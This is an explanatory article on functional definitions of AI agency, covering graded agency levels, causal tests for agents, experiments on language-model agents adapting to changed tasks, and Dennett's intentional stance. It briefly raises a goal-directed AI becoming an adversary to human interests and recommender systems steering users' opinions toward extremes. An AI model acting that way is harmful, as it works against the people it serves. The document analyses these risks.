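# Functional definitions of AI agency: reactive, goal-directed, preference-forming and self-modifying systems

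## What a functional definition of agency is, and the four levels

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a company or computer program. A functional definition of agency identifies agents by what they do and can do, regardless of what they are made of or whether they have experiences. Philosophers have discussed agency since Aristotle, and computer scientists took up the word "agent" in the 1970s. A definition is needed more now that AI systems search the web, write and run software and make purchases for users, because researchers and vendors call very different things agents. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares two papers from the same AI conference, one about a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions and the other about programs that learn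 by trial and error to play hide and seek. Both papers call their systems agents.

Defining agency by function is not an engineer's shortcut. The standard account in philosophy, which owes most to Donald Davidson, ties agency to intentional action, meaning action that springs from beliefs, desires and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the capacity for such action as a matter of having the right functional organisation: the being's beliefs and desires would cause the right movements in the right way. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, speak of a "functional kind", a set of capacities that enable a system to accomplish things when they occur together. They list seven:

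- representing the surroundings and the available behaviours
- having goals or values
- attaching expected values to behaviours
- choosing on that basis
- planning and self-monitoring
- learning from failed expectations
- doing all of this without outside control

A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, yet it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef, so it has a few of the seven properties. A grain of sand that the current carries along the same path has none. *Agency as a functional kind* instead proposes a single essential property, the agent's ability to model the consequences of its possible actions.

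Functional definitions are practical because outsiders can check how a system functions, and most of the consequences follow from that. *Agency from a causal perspective* warns that a goal-directed machine could become a capable adversary if its goals conflict with human interests. This warning applies whether or not the machine has an inner life.

### Consciousness and moral responsibility

Some philosophers will object that beliefs and desires are conscious states, so a system without experience cannot have them. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report co-written by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes both this position and a less strict one, on which a state counts as a belief or desire if it plays the right role, roughly that of representing how things are or how they ought to be. Someone who takes the stricter position can still use a functional definition if they use other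 words for the states that guide the machine. Nobody can currently settle the matter by looking for consciousness directly. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have felt experiences, but they add that science understands very little about felt experience or its physical basis. A definition of agency that depended on that understanding could not be applied yet.

Moral responsibility is a further question. A moral agent is a being that can have duties to others, and a moral patient is one to which others can have duties. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* observes that people call it bad when a hurricane kills someone, but also call it wrong when a rational agent knowingly does so. Many philosophers tie that difference to the ability to reason about one's own actions, which is more than most functional definitions require. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial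 Intelligence* (2024) accordingly allows that an artificial system can count as an intentional agent without bearing any moral responsibility. Legal accountability may require less. Chai and Railton point out that courts fine companies and regulators break them up, although a company has no unified psyche and no moral emotions.

Whether a system is an agent and whether it matters morally are not completely separate questions. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* treats it as a realistic possibility that a demanding kind of agency is enough to make a system a moral patient even without consciousness, while granting that many philosophers reject this. A finding of agency can therefore support an ethical argument, though it cannot replace one. Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its moral and social weight, and writes "agenticness" instead.

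### A working definition in three parts

Under a short functional definition, an agent is a system that evaluates options, forms preferences among them and acts on those preferences. A system can do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

To evaluate options, a system needs an outcome model, meaning whatever part of it represents how actions lead to results, and its choice must depend on that model. The test is to change the results and see whether the choice changes too. The dung beetle fails this test. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), describes how the beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Someone who had watched only undisturbed beetles might well have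 thought they had foresight.

A preference is a stable disposition to choose one option over another across situations. A tester can look for one by offering the same pair of options in different words, in a different order and on different occasions. The tester can also check for cycles, in which a system picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No utility function fits such choices. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system favours more, so A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. Consistent choices are evidence that a preference exists, but they don't show where it came from. To learn that, the tester needs to know the system's code, its instructions and the targets its developers used in training.

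A system can appear to act on preferences merely by describing them. A stated preference is what a system says it would choose, and a revealed preference is what it chooses when it must carry out the choice or live with it. A text-generating program can rank options fluently while issuing commands that follow a different order, and only choices with consequences will reveal the mismatch.

Russell and Norvig use a lookup table to illustrate a limit of behavioural tests. A table that listed the right action for every possible history of inputs would behave exactly like an agent that reasons, without evaluating anything. For chess alone, it would need about 35 to the power of 100 entries, which is too many to build. Tables and rules of a practical size cover only some situations, so a tester has a fair chance of detecting them by trying others.

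The closest published definition to the three-part one comes from IBM Research. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) attributes "functional agency" to a system that meets three conditions: it generates actions towards some objective, it represents how actions relate to outcomes, and it adapts its behaviour when that relationship changes. The paper describes this as autonomy about means and leaves out the stronger condition of autonomy about ends, where a system generates its own goals.

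The three-part definition is ambiguous on this point because "forms preferences" has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a system forms a preference whenever it works out that one option scores higher than another by a standard somebody supplied. The strong reading requires the system to develop a standard that nobody supplied. Many chess programs satisfy the weak reading every time they pick a move, but the strong reading excludes them, along with many other systems that engineers call agents. Much of the disagreement about whether current AI systems are agents comes from people using different readings.

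### The four levels in one heating controller

Writers on AI often rank systems from reactive to goal-directed to preference-forming to self-modifying. One household device, redesigned three times, can show the differences. The comparison requires the term "policy", which means the rule, possibly random, by which a system turns observations into actions.

A **reactive** system applies a fixed rule to its present input and does not weigh outcomes. The first controller's only rule is to turn the boiler on when the room is below 20 °C and off otherwise. Any knowledge the device embodies about boilers and rooms came from the engineer who chose that rule.

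**Goal-directed.** The second controller has a weather forecast, a list of electricity prices and a utility function from the manufacturer, which starts at zero and subtracts the cost in euros and 0.5 for every degree-hour the room is below 20 °C. At four in the morning it compares heating now with waiting until seven. If the day turns out cold, heating now at the cheap night rate will cost €1.80 and leave no shortfall, for a utility of −1.80. Waiting will cost €1.50 and leave a shortfall of three degree-hours, for a utility of −3.00. If the day turns out mild, heating now scores −0.90 and waiting scores −0.80. The controller weights each plan's scores by the probability of a cold or mild day, adds them and picks the plan with the higher total. With these numbers, it waits only when the chance of a cold day is below about 8 per cent.

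A goal-directed system selects actions for their outcomes, and changes those actions when the outcomes change. Using a forecast does not by itself make this controller goal-directed. An engineer could write a fixed rule that said "heat at four if the forecast is below zero", and the device would still be reactive. If the electricity company abolishes the night rate, the planner needs only the new price list to produce a different plan, whereas a device with the fixed rule keeps heating at four until someone rewrites the rule.

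A **preference-forming** system comes to rank options in ways that nobody specified for it. In the second controller, somebody set the trade-off between comfort and money by choosing the figure of 0.5. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the formula with a neural network trained on records from thousands of homes, with the broad aim of keeping customers subscribed. Engineers who examine the network find that it gives up a degree of warmth to save 30 cents in the evening but not to save 80 cents in the morning, and that this holds across houses and seasons. No one wrote that ranking down, asked for it or trained towards it.

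It is hard to draw the line at which a system forms preferences of its own. A heating controller that learns from how its owner turns the dial how much she will pay for a degree of warmth has estimated her preference, but it hasn't formed one itself. Every ranking in a trained system has causes in its training, just as a person's tastes have causes in their upbringing, so "nobody specified" has to mean that no person stated the ranking or used it as the target. Targets can be more or less precise, so whether someone specified a ranking is a matter of degree.

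**Self-modifying.** A self-modifying system makes lasting changes to the parts of itself that determine how it acts. The last controller can also edit its own program. When it finds that planning in one-hour steps wastes heat, it writes and saves a planner that uses ten-minute steps, which it runs from the next morning. Replacing the planner counts as self-modification, as would changing the exchange rate between comfort and money. Storing tonight's forecast does not, because tomorrow's forecast overwrites it and the controller still plans in the same way.

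The order of the four levels suggests a ranking, but not everyone accepts one. Chai and Railton, for instance, prefer to place agents in a space of several dimensions.

### Where the levels come from

Engineers had drawn most of these distinctions by the mid-1990s. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The definition is deliberately broad and includes even a clock, which they treat as a degenerate agent with no perceptions. They describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Their textbook divides agents into five classes.

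| Class | How it arrives at an action | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Applies if-then rules to the current input | Reactive |
| Model-based reflex | Keeps a record of what it cannot currently observe, then applies rules | Reactive, with memory |
| Goal-based | Looks for actions that lead to a desired state | Goal-directed |
| Utility-based | Scores outcomes by degree and takes the best expected score | Goal-directed |
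| Learning | Any of the above, plus a part that improves performance from feedback | Partly self-modifying |

Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University describe the first four as increasingly general and note that a designer can turn each into a learning agent. Learning is therefore better understood as a capability that any of the four can have than as a level above them.

The table has no row for preference-forming systems because Russell and Norvig have outside observers decide what counts as success. They insist on a measure of performance "imposed by some authority", and the goal need not even appear inside the agent. This is sensible for an engineer with a job to get done, but the preference-forming level comes closer to the philosophers' demand, reported in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, that a real agent deliberate about goals it has determined for itself.

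In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) separated two uses of the word "agent". On their weak notion, an agent is a computer system with autonomy, social ability (communicating with other agents), reactivity (responding to change in good time) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative towards a goal). Reactivity in this sense is a merit, and a highly capable planner can have it. On their strong notion, the designers also conceive or build the system using concepts usually applied to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings warned that without such distinctions "agent" might become a "noise" term, and thirty years later Bent complained that it had.

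The same survey describes a dispute over how to build agents that gave the reactive level its name. A deliberative architecture contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and makes decisions by something like logical inference. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, took descriptions of the world, the goal and the available actions, and searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. Such programs proved slow, and in the mid-1980s David Chapman obtained theoretical results indicating that even refined versions would be unusable under time pressure. Rodney Brooks at MIT then built robots on a reactive architecture, with no central world model and no complex symbolic reasoning. Layers of simple behaviours competed for control of the robot, and basic ones such as avoiding obstacles took precedence. The robots did tasks that would have been impressive for a machine that used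 symbolic reasoning.

Brooks's robots show that a system can do well in its usual surroundings with nothing that resembles evaluation, so grading agency by performance can mislead. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling gave a stronger example. Their software compiled a goal and a set of rules for achieving it into a digital circuit. All the reasoning about goals took place during compilation, and the circuit manipulated no symbols when it ran.

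### How a language model becomes an agent

Most systems now called agents are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called weights, and these normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model's context is the text it can use when producing its next output, including the user's request and whatever the model has already written. By itself, the model can only respond to a prompt.

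The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Suppose the heating company puts a language model in charge of the boiler. Every hour the scaffold places the owner's instructions, the room temperature and the electricity prices in the context, along with descriptions of two tools, a boiler switch and a weather service. If the model writes a request for the forecast, the scaffold fetches it, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If the model writes a command to heat, the scaffold operates the switch. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished. Because the context can hold only a limited amount of text, the scaffold also saves notes to a file and brings them back later.

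Working systems follow this pattern with more elaborate parts. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* describes ReAct, which alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, and Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and keeping the useful ones in a library for reuse. The tools matter as much as the model, since they determine what the system can do and observe, as Miehling and colleagues emphasise.

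The weights don't change during such a run. The system stores everything it picks up in the context or in saved files. Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation and distinguish it from parametric adaptation, in which the system updates the policy's parameters. Chai and Railton mention an exception, test-time training, which lets a system keep adapting during use. The distinction affects which level a system is assigned. Voyager's growing library makes a lasting change to how it plays, but its underlying network stays the same. Whether Voyager modifies itself therefore depends on whether "Voyager" refers to the network alone or to the network together with its scaffold.

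Four rival views of agency differ on which systems are agents. On one view, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. On another, a system is an agent if treating it as one gives the best predictions of its behaviour, an idea that goes back to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On a more sceptical view, whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame, meaning the observer's choices of boundary, variables and standards. On the most demanding view, a system is an agent only if it has ends of its own, such as a living thing's continued existence, rather than only ends that others have supplied.

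## The view that an agent adapts when its actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. It uses the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, and would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. It contrasts the firm with a rock that happens to block a pipe, which would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

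An observer who recorded only the flow of water might conclude that a rock blocking it was there to stop it. The definition is attractive because it lets an experimenter distinguish purpose from luck, by changing the effects of a system's behaviour and checking whether the behaviour changes too. The experimenter needs no access to the system's inner workings, and need not know beforehand which part of it makes decisions or what those decisions are for, because the experiment is meant to reveal both. The test also works on systems whose behaviour is too simple to show a clear pattern, such as one that only ever chooses between left and right.

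### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the ground is icy, so it lands where it steps with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that steps right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slides left and the cheese is there instead:

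0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Stepping left wins the cheese with probability 0.30, so the mouse should step right.

A causal model normally has a variable for each event and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the step affects where the mouse lands, and where it lands affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each event, which sets how the event depends on its causes. The mechanism for the step is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the landing place is the chance of sliding, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right.

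1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed and make sure the mouse knows. If the chance that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1, stepping right wins with probability 0.30 and stepping left with 0.70.
2. See whether the policy changes. A mouse that now steps left has responded to the new odds.
3. Make the same change after disconnecting the step from its effects, for instance by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it does. An agent would no longer have a reason to respond. If the policy still shifts, something other than the consequences is moving it.
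4. Disconnect the landing place from the cheese, so that the mouse has the same chance of cheese wherever it lands, and then change the ice. If the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

Changing the ice and the cheese together helps check whether the mouse has only learned to switch sides whenever something changes. If the mouse lands where it steps only a quarter of the time, and the cheese stays on the right, stepping left becomes the better choice. If the cheese moves as well, the two reversals cancel out, so stepping right is again the better choice and reaches the cheese with probability 0.70. A mouse that switched sides at any change would get this combination wrong.

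The mouse must have a chance to learn of the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it on the grid repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier rounds. Moving the cheese for every round is a change of mechanism, and the experimenter records the result once the mouse's behaviour has settled. Secretly moving the cheese in a single later round is a different kind of intervention. Failing to respond to it is not evidence against agency, because even a perfect agent would step the wrong way.

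### Thermostats, frozen policies and recommenders

The rock fails the test, and so does a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat still switches the unit on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the cooling unit, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process, taken together, pass the test.

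Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. A policy that is frozen after training generally cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do, so it usually isn't an agent on its own. They count the training process as an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

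On this view, a frozen policy is not an agent, even if it plays brilliant chess, because it would not adapt if its moves had different consequences. If the rules changed so that whoever gave checkmate lost, a frozen policy trained on the old rules would go on giving checkmate. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on where the observer draws its boundary and which variables the model includes.

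The test can also reveal influence that designers have overlooked. Critics worry that systems that recommend videos or articles push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. A standard causal diagram suggested that the recommender would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues considered what would happen if people reacted differently to recommendations. If the user model is built from past clicks, as is common, different reactions would lead to different predictions and therefore a different recommendation policy. The policy thus depends on how recommendations change people, which on this view is a sign of goal-directed influence.

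Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose an optimal policy after every change and break ties in a fixed way, and the experimenter must be able to impose any mechanism and make the agents aware of it. The proof also excludes some common situations. For example, when a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure merges them into one agent. Under weaker assumptions, it can still find genuine decisions but may also report false ones.

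The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no answer, although real systems adapt to some changes and not others. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how many kinds of change it can handle, both in its environment and in its goals.

### Language models with fixed weights

A language model's weights don't change while it is in use, but its context does, so it is unclear whether its policy is frozen. Suppose the language model that runs the boiler reads a notice that the switch now works in reverse, and from then on sends the opposite commands. If its policy is the whole function from context to output, the policy is the same and only the input has changed. If its policy is the rule that links room temperatures to commands during the present job, reading the notice changed the policy.

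An example in the appendix to *Discovering Agents* supports the second description. A bandit algorithm is a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. Its code stays the same, but its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first, and the procedure of Kenton and colleagues classifies its choice as a decision. By the same reasoning, fixed weights should not disqualify a language model whose context records what has happened. Whether language models do adapt in this way is a question for experiment.

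*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the mouse test, using agents that work on a computer by typing commands. The researchers' software took a successful solution to a task, identified something the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a particular folder, and changed it. The goal stayed the same and the task remained solvable. Across seven models, the average success rate on the largest set of tasks fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent when nobody told the agents about the change. GPT-5.5 did best on the original tasks, and its rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent.

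In another condition, the instructions stated what had changed but gave no advice about what to do. The models recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average, with a range from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent. A system that ignored the consequences of its actions would have had no use for that information, so this is good evidence that language models can pass the test within their context. The remaining loss is hard to interpret, because a changed task may be harder even for an agent that knows about the change. Comparisons between the models may also favour GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues used it to build the tasks and kept only those it had solved at least once.

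Without the disclosure, many agents noticed that something was wrong but failed to act on it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, found a different kind of rigidity. The agents had several groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked reliably at a time, and Ye changed the reliable group without warning. DeepSeek V4 Pro often settled on one group early and kept using it after it had stopped working. GPT-5.5 usually called the reliable group along with others, so it completed at least 69 per cent of turns in every condition but scored only 0.14 out of 1 on a measure that rewards using the reliable group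 alone.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while two less capable models barely improved. A few words in the context can therefore replace a policy. This improvement is weaker evidence of agency than the recovery in Singh and colleagues' experiment, because a system can follow a fixed rule like "switch after a failure" without weighing outcomes.

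Psychologists have long tested people's flexibility by changing a rule without telling them, and researchers have adapted two of these tests for language models. The results are mixed.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, showed people and models nonsense words such as "baf" and rewarded them for correctly answering "left" or "right". At unannounced moments, the correct answer to every word reversed. A learner who understood this pattern could reverse all the answers after a single mistake, instead of relearning the words one at a time. Both people and models sometimes did this, but models did it in a smaller share of sessions. Among models with publicly available weights, the larger ones did it more often. In the successful sessions, accuracy on the trial after the first error was about 80 per cent for models and over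 90 per cent for people. These figures are less informative than they appear, because Zeng and Wang selected the successful sessions by accuracy on that same trial.

Models did better on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, even as the rule changes without notice. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model except DeepSeek made more correct matches than the human participants. The task is famous, so the models' training data probably contained many descriptions of it, which may have helped them.

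### Grades of functional agency

Miehling and colleagues built their definition of functional agency on the one in *Discovering Agents*. They turned its single test into three conditions (action generation, an outcome model and adaptation) and graded each.

Action generation is reactive if it depends only on the current observation, stateful if it also uses a running summary of the situation, and epistemic if it draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs. For outcome models, Miehling and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A system at the level of association represents which things occur together, for example that boilers run more on frosty days. At the level of intervention, it can predict what turning the boiler on will do. At the level of counterfactuals, it can infer whether the pipes would have frozen last night if the boiler had been off. For adaptation,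 the grade above contextual and parametric is reflective, which covers systems that can reconsider how they learn or change their approach altogether.

| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Autonomous car | Stateful | Intervention | Contextual |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| Language model | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
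| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

A thermostat does not have functional agency because it cannot adapt, and *Discovering Agents* reaches the same conclusion. None of the grades depends on whether a system sets its own goals.

"Intervention" is now a better grade than "association", at least for agents with tools. Miehling and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which language models confused correlation with causation. In later work by Singh and colleagues, agents given only a description of a change reached the same goal by other means, which is hard to do without some grasp of what actions bring about. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) describes agents that explore an unfamiliar environment to learn what their actions do before starting the task. This exploration proved critical in complex settings where knowledge from training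 failed. The higher grade also fits the wider argument of Miehling and colleagues, who expected tools and interaction to give a whole system more agency than its language model has alone. None of these experiments tests counterfactual reasoning, so they give no reason to raise the grade further.

Most language models still adapt during use through their context, but they can also adapt by updating their weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared fourteen ways for an agent to learn from its own attempts, on 109 tasks that included software repair and database work. Some methods kept the experience in the context, some updated the weights and some did both. Adding GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates weights, improved the average result of every context-based method. The experiment shows that updating weights during use can help, but it tested only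 one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and does not show that the practice is common.

There is also modest evidence of reflective adaptation. Singh and colleagues trained a small model to label each of its actions as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Its success rate on changed tasks was 37.9 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent for a model trained on the same tasks without the labels.

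A different scale can produce a very different ranking. MacDermott and colleagues use a ladder from Dennett, on which agents adapt by evolution, experience, planning or, at the top, learning from others. They place language models at the top because people can teach them through a prompt and because they learn so much from human writing. In the IBM table, language models are graded below a robotic gripper on both outcome model and adaptation.

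### Why broad adaptation requires a causal model

An engineer could easily make a thermostat adapt to one change, such as the installation of a cooling unit, by adding a rule for it. But nobody could write a separate rule for every possible change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

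Richens and Everitt's theorem uses regret, the amount by which a policy's expected utility falls short of the best achievable. If a system keeps its regret low after every change in a large class, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The model is exact if the system always acts optimally, and for small regrets the error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

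A simplified version of the mouse's task shows how the proof works. In this version there is no ice, and the mouse only has to guess where the cheese is. The experimenter announces that, with probability m, someone will put the cheese on the left regardless of where it was. The chance that it is on the right is then 0.9 × (1 − m). An optimal mouse guesses right until this chance falls below one half, at m = 4/9, or about 0.44. An observer who sees the guess change at that point can recover the original probability from the mouse's behaviour alone by calculating 0.5 ÷ (1 − 4/9) = 0.9. If the mouse switched only at m = 0.5, it would never lose more than 0.10 in expected cheese, but the observer would infer a probability of 1.0. Richens and Everitt extend this method to all the variables that affect utility, including those the agent never observes.

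The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Guessing where the cheese is meets this condition, as does diagnosing a disease. Walking on the ice does not, because the step changes the mouse's position.
- The best policy must depend on the environment, so that some changes call for a different policy.
- Regret must stay low after every "local" change to every environmental variable, and after every random mixture of such changes. A local change resets or shifts one variable without reference to the others.
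- The environment must not be one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a variable has no effect on expected utility.

The agent also knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unannounced change is at least as hard and so requires at least as much knowledge.

No existing language model comes close to meeting the third condition. The agents in Singh and colleagues' experiment lost about 30 percentage points on average after a single undisclosed change. Richens and Everitt expect that a system that copes with fewer changes will have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem doesn't prove this. The theorem establishes that the policies and the model contain the same information, but not that a system consults its model when it acts. An impossibly large table that listed a good policy for every change would satisfy the theorem without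 evaluating anything, just as Russell and Norvig's lookup table would play chess.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to tasks in which the agent's actions affect the environment, as in the example of the mouse on the ice. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one fixed environment. Together with Richens and Everitt's theorem, it implies that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to cope with new goals.

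Yamin and colleagues studied agents that must discover which environment they are in. Suppose the mouse on the ice is in one of two worlds that look the same, but the cheese is usually on the right in one and usually on the left in the other. If the mouse's memory is also the same in both, it will step right equally often in both. The better step is worth 0.40 more than the worse one in either world, so the mouse must fall short of the best policy by at least 0.20 in at least one of them. Yamin and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in environments where the best action from the same position differs, its memory must contain something that distinguishes those environments. In a language-model agent with fixed weights, only the context and the files the scaffold saves can hold that information.

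## The view that agency is what best predicts behaviour

The test devised by Kenton and colleagues needs an experimenter who can change what a system's actions do, whereas a standard proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett needs only an observer. By Dennett's standard, a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that someone can predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance and contrasts it with the physical and design stances. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to whatever the system is made of, while one taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed. The design stance lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips, but predicting what the clock will do when full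 of liquid helium requires physics.

The intentional stance ignores the design as well. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had already applied this method to a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. One can predict which way the mouse will go without studying its brain. He also applied it to chess computers, which had become too complicated for even their designers to predict move by move, so an opponent did better to look for the most rational move. He thought the prediction would be the same whether one called the states behind the moves beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".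 This account of agency is functional because a system qualifies "whatever its innards", in the words of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988).

The stance can yield predictions from little information. Suppose someone overhears a woman on the telephone agreeing that her husband will be home within the hour, bring his boss to dinner and pick up some wine. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. Someone working from physics alone would have to trace the car through every junction on the way to make the same prediction.

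### Lecterns, Martians and thermostats

Dennett considers the objection that everything passes his test. We could correctly predict that a lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and complicated computers, attributing beliefs and desires lets us make predictions that we could not practically make in any other way.

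This view seems to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to mention its beliefs, and the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict human beings just as mechanically, particle by particle. Dennett replied that such Martians would still miss something real. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors, without seeing that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. For Dennett, observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

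This is a firmer position than the one he took in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's attempts to explain and predict it. It is convincing about people, whose behaviour has patterns that no observer invented. But anyone who wants to measure agency must still decide how well the stance has to predict behaviour and which other descriptions it has to outperform.

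Dennett accepted that even a thermostat qualifies to a very small degree. Its "beliefs" are barely about heat, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would fit fewer other settings, and its states would be more definitely about the room it heats. He saw "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to a system with a real picture of the world. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on an AI-safety forum, concludes that people should argue about how far it makes sense to treat a given AI system as an agent, instead of whether AI systems will be agents.

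### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by the outputs it gives for its inputs, and an agent by what it tries to achieve. Either description can fit any system, so the question is which one makes the observed behaviour more probable. The observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

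P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each hypothesis is a weighted average of many specific descriptions. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24 possible rules, or about 280 trillion. The agent hypothesis contained four goals, one per balloon. Both hypotheses allowed for mistakes, so a triangle heading for the blue balloon could sometimes take a wrong turn.

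The likelihoods that Orseau and colleagues report translate into these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
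| Set off for one balloon, then turned towards another | Agent | Over 100 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

In this calculation, the clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one, even though it shows less competence. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so simple reactions would rarely have led there, whereas a fairly simple rule comes close to explaining the short trip to the magenta one.

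The results in the last two rows depend heavily on the observer's hypotheses. The triangle that changed goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. When they required one goal for the whole run, the calculation favoured the device description. Random movement fits neither description well, but the calculation has no third option, so it favours the device description there too.

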